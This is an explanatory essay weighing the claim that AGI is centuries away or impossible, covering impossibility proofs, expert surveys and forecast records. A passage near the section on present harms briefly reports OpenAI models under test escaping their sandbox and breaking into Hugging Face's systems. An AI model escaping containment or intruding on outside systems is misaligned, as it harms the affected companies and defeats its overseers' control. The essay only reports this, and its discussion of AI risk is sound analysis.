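# The objection that AGI is centuries away or impossible, and the replies

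## What does the objection claim, and what would follow if it were right?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Several large companies are trying to build it, and some of the people who work on it fear that it could escape human control and kill a great many people, perhaps everyone. A common answer to that fear is that AGI is centuries away or impossible, so there is no need to worry about its dangers now. This objection has stronger and weaker forms, which differ a good deal in how much they would show if true.

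### What counts as AGI

A predicted date for AGI means little unless the forecaster defines AGI. The charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft set a different test, whether the system could generate $100 billion in profit. Hanna and Bender (2025) cite that test with some scorn in *The Myth of AGI*. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, requires human-like general reasoning and the ability to do every human job that doesn't need a body. A program that only ran a hugely profitable advertising business might pass the profit test but fail the other two.

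The choice of definition can move the forecast date by decades. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers about two milestones that sound nearly alike. "High-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) meant unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" (FAOL) meant the point at which people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than humans. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and FAOL a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later, according to *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, another AISafety.info explainer.

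In September 2026 the debate shifted from when AGI would arrive to whether it already had. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the release of the model GPT-6 Astra that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). When a reporter asked if this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took the phrase as a sign that AGI is now a marketing term. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived.

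Others disagreed. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expected Astra to fail at trivial things that an eight-year-old can do. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney thought no definition was stable enough to judge the claim by. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose puzzle test Brockman had cited, saw meaningful progress but declined to call it AGI. Part of this disagreement predates Astra. According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to the first large language models, because people can ask a system that handles language to do an open-ended set of things. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before the companies took up the term, replies that a truly intelligent system would learn and reason much better than a human after reading far less.

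Brockman's announcement does not refute the objection. Somebody who says that AGI is centuries away plainly does not mean a chatbot from 2023, so it is fair to assume a demanding definition. But the more abilities the definition requires, such as plumbing, nursing, or the common sense of an eight-year-old, the later AGI will arrive and the less its arrival date will have to do with when AI becomes dangerous, because a system can break into a power grid without being able to fix a sink.

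### Four claims that people run together

The strongest version of the objection is that AGI is impossible in principle, meaning that no computer, however large, could do what a human mind does. The philosopher Barry Smith and the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe defend this version in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). A more modest version accepts that AGI is possible in principle but denies that it is feasible. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues argue that a machine could not learn a human-like mind from data with any realistic amount of computation. Both camps offer arguments they regard as proofs.

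It is hard to tell how many experts ever believed that AGI is impossible or centuries away. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni polled 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence about superintelligence, meaning an intellect that surpasses human capabilities in many fields. Of the 80 who replied, 25% answered that it would never occur and 67.5% that it would take more than 25 years, according to *Timeline of AI timelines*, an online chronology. "Never" could mean that superintelligence is impossible or only that it won't be built, and "more than 25 years" covers both 2045 and 2500. The poll was also about something beyond human level. It therefore shows little more than that flat denial was a respectable minority opinion ten years ago.

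Another version of the objection is that people can build AGI but will not do so this century. Among prominent figures, the roboticist Rodney Brooks comes about as close as anyone to holding this view. In Martin Ford's book of interviews *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), Brooks named 2200 as the year by which there would be a 50% chance that AGI had been built.

The mildest claim is that AGI will not come from present methods, or will not come in the next few years. The best-known skeptics now hold this view. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, considers large language models a dead end and left Meta to build "world models" (Dina 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). These systems are meant to grasp their surroundings and predict what will happen next. While still at Meta, LeCun guessed that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", though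 he added that it could take much longer. His disagreement is about methods, and his founding a company to pursue a better one suggests he thinks AGI could arrive this century.

LeCun dismisses the danger, which is probably why people count him on the side of the objection, but his reasons are different. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that recent incidents of AI agents breaking into outside systems came from bad design and were "totally preventable". *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that in Seoul the same month he called an AI takeover science fiction because AI improves gradually, across many fields, so no all-powerful system could appear overnight. These are arguments that people will keep control of AI, and whether they are right doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

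Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a persistent critic of language models, is further still from the objection. In December 2026, his "number one prediction" was that AGI would not arrive in 2027, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*. Marcus is skeptical of AI companies' claims about their products but still wants those products regulated. At the same event, he called for international regulation of AI modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration, and argued that the head of OpenAI should not decide whether a new model is safe.

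Hanna and Bender fit none of the four descriptions very well. They think "AGI" is too vague to refer to any particular coming technology, and that talk of it draws money and attention away from present social problems. If they are right, we have a reason to distrust announcements like Brockman's. But their argument doesn't establish when future systems will arrive or what they will be able to do, whatever they are called.

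### From "far off" to "ignore it"

Written out, the objection has two premises:

1. AGI is impossible or far off.
2. If AGI is impossible or far off, its risks need no attention now.

The conclusion is that people can set the risks aside. Most public argument is about the first premise. The second deserves more scrutiny than it gets, because it fails for most of the views people hold.

If AGI is truly impossible, the second premise holds for AGI itself. But a reader who is 95% persuaded by a proof of impossibility still leaves a 5% chance that AGI is possible. A late median date also leaves some chance of early arrival, because the median is only the point where the chance reaches one half. If we take Brooks's 2200 as the median and suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of AGI is the same in every year after 2018, there is about a 27% chance that it arrives before the end of this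 century. Someone who thinks that several discoveries must come first would give early arrival a lower chance, but hardly zero. The AI Impacts respondents' combined forecast for full automation was similarly spread out, with a median of 2116 and a 10% chance by 2037.

An example with invented numbers shows how small the chance of AGI would have to be for someone to ignore the risk. If the chance of AGI this century is 10%, which is a skeptical figure, and the chance of a catastrophe if AGI comes is 5%, then the chance of such a catastrophe is 0.5%, or one in 200. With the 5% held fixed, a person who ignores a catastrophe only when its chance is below one in 100,000 must put the chance of AGI this century below 0.02%. They must be more than 99.98% sure that it won't come, which is far more confident than "probably not in my lifetime."

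An objector can instead dispute the 5%, as LeCun in effect does. That is a legitimate reply, but it doesn't depend on how far away AGI is. An objector can also reject the whole style of reasoning, on the ground that small made-up probabilities multiplied by enormous stakes can justify almost anything. That worry is serious when the chance is one in a billion, but much less so when it is one in 200. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, an online essay, needs only the modest premises that nothing in principle prevents superintelligence and that nobody can be confident it is more than a decade away. Even this modest version is contested, since a commenter on the essay, fergusq, disputed both the probability and the conclusion the essay draws from it.

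Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive does not support the objection either, because not knowing when a technology will come is different from knowing that it is far off. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of the physicist Leo Szilard. In 1939 Szilard could warn the US government about nuclear weapons, but he could not have told it that the first one would be ready in six years.

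Even if AGI is decades away, it may still make sense to start work now. The best-known case for doing so is Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Yudkowsky argues that waiting works only if some later event will prompt everyone to begin, early enough to leave time for the work, and he doubts that any such event will come. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a self-sustaining chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Not seeing how to do something feels the same whether it is fifty years away or two. If the leading people in a field can be that wrong, everyone else will be even less able to see what is coming.

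The title comes from a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who pretended to be calm reported it only 10% of the time. A fire alarm helps because it makes leaving socially safe. Yudkowsky predicts that signs of AGI, like the smoke, will remain open to dispute until AGI arrives.

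The historical cases are hand-picked, and Yudkowsky concedes that many people who said "decades" were correct, so the essay does not show that AGI is near. It does undermine the habit of judging how far away AGI is by how far away it feels. Its forecast has held up in one respect, since in 2026 even an announcement that AGI had arrived did not settle the question. But Yudkowsky also expected talk of imminent AGI to remain embarrassing until very late, and company presidents now hold press briefings about it.

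The natural reply is that work done too early goes to waste. A safety researcher in 1985 would probably have studied programs made of hand-written rules, and little of that work would apply to neural networks. If LeCun is right about language models, much current safety research could be wasted too. This is a serious reason to reconsider what people work on and how much they spend, but a weaker reason to do nothing, because training researchers and setting up regulators take a long time and depend less on the design of the eventual system. PauseAI's *Rebutting Skeptical Arguments About AI Existential Risks* argues that safety research needs ample time even if AGI is distant, but it doesn't say how much, and nobody seems to have a good estimate. People who would rather wait are mostly putting the problem off unless they have a schedule, and Yudkowsky asks them only to write one down, listing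 what has to happen and how many years before AGI each piece must start.

Some harms do not depend on AGI. Marcus lists deepfakes, misinformation and damage to education among the present ones. OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety rules, meaning the model may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun blames leaky sandboxes. Even if he is right, someone has to build better ones before anyone settles whether Astra counts as AGI.

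### The standard reply

Defenders of AI safety usually dispute the first premise and argue that AGI may well come soon. AISafety.info gives a typical reply, with four reasons. AI took only a few years to go from high-school-level to PhD-level answers in science, mathematics and programming, so a few more years might cover the remaining distance. Current systems don't seem to lack any clear qualitative ingredient, and training similar ones with more computation may keep making them smarter. Estimates of the computing power a human-level system would need, some based on comparisons with biology, tend to put AGI in the coming decades. Finally, the people who know the technology best expect AGI fairly soon, including the academic researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both said 5 to 20 years. AISafety.info also cites LeCun as the famous skeptic, and quotes his explanation of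 "very far": "it's not centuries, it may not be decades, but it's several years."

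## Has anyone shown that AGI is impossible?

Several people say they have proved that AGI is impossible, but none of their proofs is generally accepted. One reason to expect such proofs to fail is that humans have general intelligence and their brains are physical systems, so at least one kind of physical process can produce it.

### The argument from brains

The argument assumes that the brain does the thinking, without help from a soul. A reader who believes otherwise can reject the argument for that reason, but some of the firmest opponents of AGI don't. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) hold that AGI is mathematically impossible, yet they call their position a version of strict materialism.

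Even for a materialist, the existence of brains doesn't show that a digital computer could do the same work, because a brain is not a digital computer. It also doesn't show what resources the computer would need. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to ours, and a finished brain runs on about 20 watts, but an engineer can't work out from either figure what the same abilities would require in silicon.

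To argue that a computer could do what a brain does, defenders often appeal to a principle, proposed by the physicist David Deutsch in 1985, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Deutsch had a quantum computer in mind, because ordinary computers cannot perfectly simulate quantum systems. If the principle is true and the brain is a finite physical system, a large enough quantum computer could simulate a brain.

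Landgrebe and Smith correctly answer that the principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. They add that the simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, as well as the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information, and that nobody could ever measure all this. They are surely right about that too, but it only rules out building AGI by copying a brain particle by particle, which nobody is trying to do. They also object that even an exact simulation of one brain could not predict an open environment, but the original brain can't do that either, and it has general intelligence.

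So the argument from brains means that someone who calls AGI impossible has to name something brains do that machines cannot, but it doesn't prove that computers can have general intelligence.

### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas, in a 1961 paper, and the physicist Roger Penrose, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), thought mathematics showed that human minds can do something no computer can. Their argument uses formal systems, which are sets of axioms plus mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, a sentence G that amounts to "F cannot prove G". If F is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true.

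Lucas's argument then goes roughly like this:

1. A computer that proves mathematical statements is equivalent to some formal system F.
2. Suppose that a human mathematician is equivalent to such a computer.
3. If F is consistent, it cannot prove its own sentence G.
4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
5. The mathematician can therefore do something that F cannot, so the supposition was false, whichever computer we started with.

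The weak point is step 4. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional statement too. To assert G itself, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to capture everything the mathematician can prove, and Gödel also showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, against an earlier version of the argument. It also isn't obvious that human mathematicians are consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction in it.

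Penrose answered that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, so his argument should apply to the ideal standard of proof they aim at. But then the argument is about an idealized mathematician, and we would still have to know that this mathematician is consistent. AGI doesn't need to meet that ideal either. A machine that makes mistakes and later catches some of them, as people do, could fail to prove its own Gödel sentence and still do all the intellectual work that humans do.

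The conclusion is also narrower than it sounds. The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy notes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) that Penrose allows that human thought may be some kind of computation, but one that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a digital computer) could not carry out. If that were true, someone might still build an artificial intelligence that used the same physics as the brain.

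### The brain as a complex system

Landgrebe and Smith base their argument on what they call complex systems. The parts of such a system depend on one another, energy keeps flowing in and out, and the system's behavior varies with context and changes as the system evolves. Brains are complex systems in this sense, and so are the environments people deal with. Computers can only run algorithms, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model. If nobody can obtain an adequate model of a complex system, they argue, no amount of computation will reproduce what the system does.

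The mathematical core of the argument is ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following a single case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from Ole Peters, who works on the foundations of economics. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average wealth of many players grows by 5% a round. But one win and one loss leave a player with 90% of their starting wealth, so almost every player loses about 5% a round in the long run.

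They apply this to machine learning. A learning algorithm adjusts a program until it makes few errors on past examples. Theory guarantees good performance on new examples only if they come from the same probability distribution as the old ones. Human behavior and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so in their view the new examples never come from that distribution, and success in training guarantees nothing about later performance.

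This seems right, but the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean that failure is certain. Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, yet a few lines of code can simulate it perfectly. Landgrebe and Smith concede that the gamble is too simple to represent real complex systems, but then something other than non-ergodicity must prevent us from modeling those systems. They also say that human brains respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this is what intelligence is. If brains can do this after a finite education in a changing world, we need some reason beyond the fact that the world changes to think machines could not.

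Rapaport (2023), a colleague of Smith's at the University at Buffalo, reviews Landgrebe and Smith's book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* and disputes a different premise, that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software. Rapaport compares them to someone who argues that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder and that no ladder can be long enough. Rapaport uses "emulate" to mean doing what a system does in the same way, perhaps down to the internal steps, and "simulate" to mean only producing the same outputs from the same inputs, by any method. Rapaport argues that AGI requires at most simulation, and not of any particular person, since anything within the range of human ability would do. Nor would the simulation have to be perfect, because humans aren't. A self-driving car is worth having if it has fewer serious accidents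 than human drivers, even if nobody can prove mathematically that it is safe.

Rapaport also points out that "cannot be modeled" could mean either that no existing mathematics can model complex systems or that no mathematics ever could. The book gives evidence for the first claim, but its conclusion requires the second. Mathematicians have proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually halt, by showing that assuming otherwise leads to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof. They cite Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out the necessary revolution in mathematics, which is an appeal to authority.

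Rapaport's reply also has a gap. It shows that AGI might need much less than a perfect model of the brain, but not that any model we can actually build would be good enough. We can only find that out by building systems and testing them. Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on fresh problems kept out of the training data, because they think machines cannot cope with sequences absent from that data. But they wrote this in October 2026, a year in which AI systems proved theorems whose proofs nobody had written down before.

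### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make the most precise attempt at a proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept that cognition is a form of computation, but claim to prove that machine learning cannot produce AGI with a realistic amount of time and data.

Their proof uses computational complexity theory, which studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, n. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n². It is intractable if the number of steps grows faster than that for every method, as 2^n does. When n is 100, a computer that performs a billion steps a second would take a hundred-thousandth of a second to perform n² steps and about 40 trillion years to perform 2^n.

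NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most experts believe that no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem (the conjecture that P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it. Van Rooij and colleagues use "intractable" to mean NP-hard, so their result depends on an unproved assumption of this kind.

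They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on human behavior and may use any learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet. Each data point pairs a situation s with a behavior b that a human might show in it. Ingenia can keep drawing such pairs from a distribution D. Situations and behaviors are strings of zeros and ones, and n is the length of the strings that describe situations. B is the set of all possible behaviors, and Bₛ is the smaller set of behaviors that would be human-like in situation s. The "AI-by-Learning" problem is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

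Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that A does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the probability of doing so by picking a behavior at random, and ε(n) is a small margin above that. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviors are human-like, random picking works 1% of the time, and A has to do only slightly better than 1%. Ingenia needs to find such a program only with some probability δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) may shrink as n grows, as long as they stay above 1/n^d for some fixed d. The authors deliberately chose these weak requirements. They reason that if even this task is intractable, building a real human-like AI from messy data must be harder still.

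They then connect AI-by-Learning to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Here the data are strings of n bits, each with a label that is either 0 or 1, and the solver has a promise that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of size at most k predicts the label correctly every time, or no program of that size predicts it with a probability higher than

1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ))

where δ is now a constant between 0 and 1. The second term shrinks so quickly that this is practically a coin flip. The task is to say which of the two is true. It sounds easy to tell perfection from coin-flipping, but van Rooij and colleagues draw on a 2022 proof by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara that it is intractable.

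Now suppose that Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Anybody could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly:

1. Give the method the labeled strings, as if the strings were situations and the labels were human behaviors, and set K equal to k.
2. Take the program that the method produces and count how often it predicts the label correctly on fresh samples.
3. Do this many times and keep the best program.
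4. If the best program clearly beats 50%, answer that a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, answer that no program beats chance.

If a perfect program exists, enough attempts will almost certainly find a program that does clearly better than chance. If no program beats chance, the method cannot find one. The answer is very probably correct in both cases, and each step is fast. The method would therefore quickly solve a problem that is supposed to have no fast solution, so Ingenia's fast method cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia theorem. They conclude that any AI produced in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which seems human-like only until somebody tests it rigorously.

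*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024), a rebuttal published in 2026 in the same journal as the original, argues that the procedure goes wrong in its first step. That step gives the learning method strings and labels that may have nothing to do with people. A method that learned human behavior quickly might fail on them, and no contradiction would follow. The proof works only if D can be any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly. But then the theorem is about learning arbitrary patterns, and it has been well known since the 1980s that some patterns are easy to produce but infeasible to learn, such as the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles data in a way that is very hard to reverse.

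Human behavior has a lot of structure. A person playing chess nearly always makes legal moves, and a person writing English mostly produces English sentences. A learning method can exploit this structure, and nobody has shown that there is too little of it for human behavior to be learnable.

Guerzhoy supports this by showing that the same proof would lead to false conclusions. The proof doesn't depend on the data being about humans, so replacing "human behavior" throughout with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection, would show that no program can feasibly learn to classify those photographs. Programs have been learning to do so since 2012. A defender could answer that ImageNet is one task of fixed size, while the theorem concerns what happens as situations grow more complex. That answer doesn't work against Guerzhoy's simpler example. The same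 proof would imply that it is intractable to learn whether an image is darker or brighter than a set level, which is easy for images of any size.

This objection seems to me decisive against the headline claim.

 

Van Rooij has pointed out that the theorem covers only distributions that a computer can sample from quickly. Guerzhoy answers that this restriction still allows endless data that no human would generate, including gibberish. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats the result and adds that the sun will die out before machine learning yields AGI, but it doesn't address Guerzhoy's objection.

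Somebody might still repair the proof. People can carry out algorithms with pen and paper, perhaps including ones whose output no learner could predict, so some human behavior may be unlearnable. Guerzhoy replies that the task may become much easier if the data include the intermediate steps. If the data leave out something essential, such as a secret key, a learner's failure to predict the output is unsurprising and has little to do with intelligence. A successful repair would have to define "human-like" mathematically and show that the unlearnable part of human behavior matters.

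Even a repaired proof might not rule out AGI, because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases of a problem, and computers often solve the cases that come up in practice. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that AI and other advances already provide "most of the good implications of P=NP", although the conjecture remains open.

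Guerzhoy applies the argument from brains in a 2026 paper, arguing that if no physical process could feasibly produce a creature with human-level language, then either P = NP or our existence is an exponentially unlikely accident. This works against anyone who says that human-level intelligence is intractable to produce by any means. It works less well against van Rooij and colleagues, because their theorem is about learning from samples of human behavior, and evolution had no humans to imitate.

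### Most of these are claims about learning

Guerzhoy sorts arguments against language models by the kind of limit they assert. A skeptic might hold that human-level language is uncomputable, is computable but intractable, can't be learned by a model from a feasible amount of data, is beyond what the models have the capacity to represent, or isn't a computational process at all. A surprising number of the arguments are about learning, including some that sound more fundamental.

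Yann LeCun objects that language models lack a model of the world. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as one likes, which suggests that some network could represent a world model. It is unclear whether training on text would ever find that network. Landgrebe and Smith's objection is also largely about learning, since they accept that networks can represent enough but deny that anyone could learn the right function from data.

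This makes such objections easier to test but weaker as proofs of impossibility. How much a system can learn from a given amount of data is a matter of degree, and it may change with the architecture or the source of data. For example, a skeptic could be right about systems trained on text but wrong about systems trained on video or robots that learn by acting.

Arguments about understanding or consciousness do not show a limit on what a machine can do. In John Searle's Chinese room, a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules so well that outsiders mistake the replies for a native speaker's. Searle accepts the performance and denies only that it involves understanding.

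None of this shows that AGI is coming. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that anyone who calls it inevitable should provide a feasible procedure for building it, and Guerzhoy agrees that no proof of inevitability exists. But he expects that if anyone ever builds a system with human-level language, they will do so before anyone proves that such a system is possible.

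## Do experts and forecasters expect AGI this century, and should their record count against them?

Over the past decade, nearly every large survey and forecasting site has given AGI better than even odds of arriving before 2100. The main exception is the AI Impacts forecast for full automation of labor, which has a median of 2116. Skeptics reply that experts have been promising AGI since the 1950s, so their forecasts are worth little.

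### Surveys of AI researchers

The AI Impacts figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in 2025 by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. In October 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than the 50% date of 2060 in a smaller 2022 survey. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. Between 2016 and 2022 the 50% date had moved by only one year.

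The 2116 date for FAOL came from the 774 respondents who answered that question. The gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates is strange, because jobs consist of tasks, and once machines do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to think of a job left over. Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than sixty years in all three of their surveys, and they write that they don't know why. One difference between the questions is that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Another is that FAOL respondents first had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Having just thought about a job that is hard to automate, they may well have chosen a later date.

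The 2116 figure gives the skeptic some support. Nothing in the survey shows that 2047 is the more considered answer, and a defender of AI safety who quotes only 2047 is choosing the convenient number. However, both questions cover physical work, which AGI doesn't require if it is defined by intellectual work. If the last jobs to be automated are ones like wiring a house, AGI could arrive long before FAOL.

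The form of the question also affected the answers. Half the respondents named the years by which they thought the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half were given fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave a probability for each. The two methods should produce the same dates, but the 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away (about 2040) for people who named years and 34 years away (about 2057) for people who named probabilities. The published date of 2047 combines the two sets of answers. As Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, this requires choosing what kind of curve to fit to each person's answers and how to combine the curves. Differences this large suggest that most respondents had no firm date in mind.

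Older surveys gave similar dates. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a median estimate of a 50% chance by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075, though they asked only about machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. A 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), gave a 50% chance by 2060.

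Skeptics also cite a poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. AAAI (2025), the report of its presidential panel on the future of AI research, found that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The poll had 475 participants, 67% of them academics, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. A respondent could give this answer and still expect AGI in 2045 from a method nobody has invented yet. The poll therefore supports the mild claim that present methods won't be enough, but not the claim that AGI won't arrive this century.

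### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, along with superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026 it asked about a commercially available AI system that could do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a 90th-percentile professional, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. This description is closer to what most people mean by AGI than either HLMI or FAOL.

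Panelists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They then gave the year they would expect this agreement, if it came at all. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median probability was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. The median year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

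The year 2050 is conditional on the panel eventually agreeing. An expert who gave both median answers would put the overall chance by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%. The experts' conditional forecast reached 75% in 2065, which makes the overall chance 60% by then. The overall chance would pass 50% in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough, because the two medians need not come from the same person, but it shows that "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates the result.

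The remaining 20% covers every way the panel might fail to reach a majority by 2100. AGI could be impossible, or take longer than that to build. A war or a ban could stop the work. The system might exist but cost ten times a human wage, or the panelists might still disagree about whether it qualifies, as people did about Astra. The median expert's probability that AGI will not arrive this century is therefore probably somewhat below 20%, but it would have to be close to 100% to justify ignoring the risk.

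### Metaculus

Metaculus is a public website that combines its users' probability forecasts into one community forecast. It opened a question on AGI in August 2020, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* Manifold, a prediction market that runs a question of the same title, reproduces the criteria. A single system has to do all of the following:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, with text, images and audio, in which the judges are actively trying to expose the machine
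- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, given suitable robot hardware
- score at least 75% on every subject, and 90% on average, in a large set of exam-style questions
- solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

The median answer in 2020 was about 2070, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and people checked. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, written around the release of GPT-4 in 2023, gives a median of October 2031, down from mid-2057 a year before. The median has moved much less since then. It was April 2030 in February 2025, about 2033 in early 2026, and April 2030 again by early December 2026, when about 1,900 people were forecasting.

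The community has also thought it very unlikely that AGI is centuries away. In February 2025, it gave a 1.7% chance of a date after 2199 on the same Metaculus question (2020).

There are good reasons not to rely on this number. Anyone can join Metaculus, and people who choose to forecast AGI are probably more excited about AI than most. Sarma and colleagues point out that the criteria set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI. A system could meet all four and still be unable to hold an office job for a month. The criteria can also be too strict, since a system that did the work of a whole law firm would fail if it couldn't build the car. Metaculus users have a good record on questions that resolve within a few years, but no AGI question has resolved, so nobody knows whether that record extends to AGI. The median also moved by almost forty years within three years, so it can't have been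 reliable both before and after the change.

### Seventy years of failed predictions

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". Two years later Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, predicted that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". Both were wrong, though they knew as much about AI as anyone alive. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous online catalogue, lists their predictions along with later failures, including one from 1988, when the roboticist Hans Moravec was confident that computers would have humanlike abilities by around 2010.

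*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes a cycle that has repeated several times since the 1950s, in which optimistic predictions and heavy investment give way to disappointment and funding cuts. Mitchell blames this partly on how little anyone understands about intelligence. If that is right, researchers could be making the same mistake now, since they can't easily tell how much of the problem is left. Mitchell's examples of technologies that had proved harder than expected were self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions, though ChatGPT, a conversational system, came out the following year.

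People whom defenders of AI safety like to cite have made similar mistakes more recently. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. He now admits he was wrong, as Bolt (2026) reports in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do to This Job*. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks both predictions as missed. Only one of the five forecasts the site has settled came true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But the site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, which are not a fair sample of what people expected.

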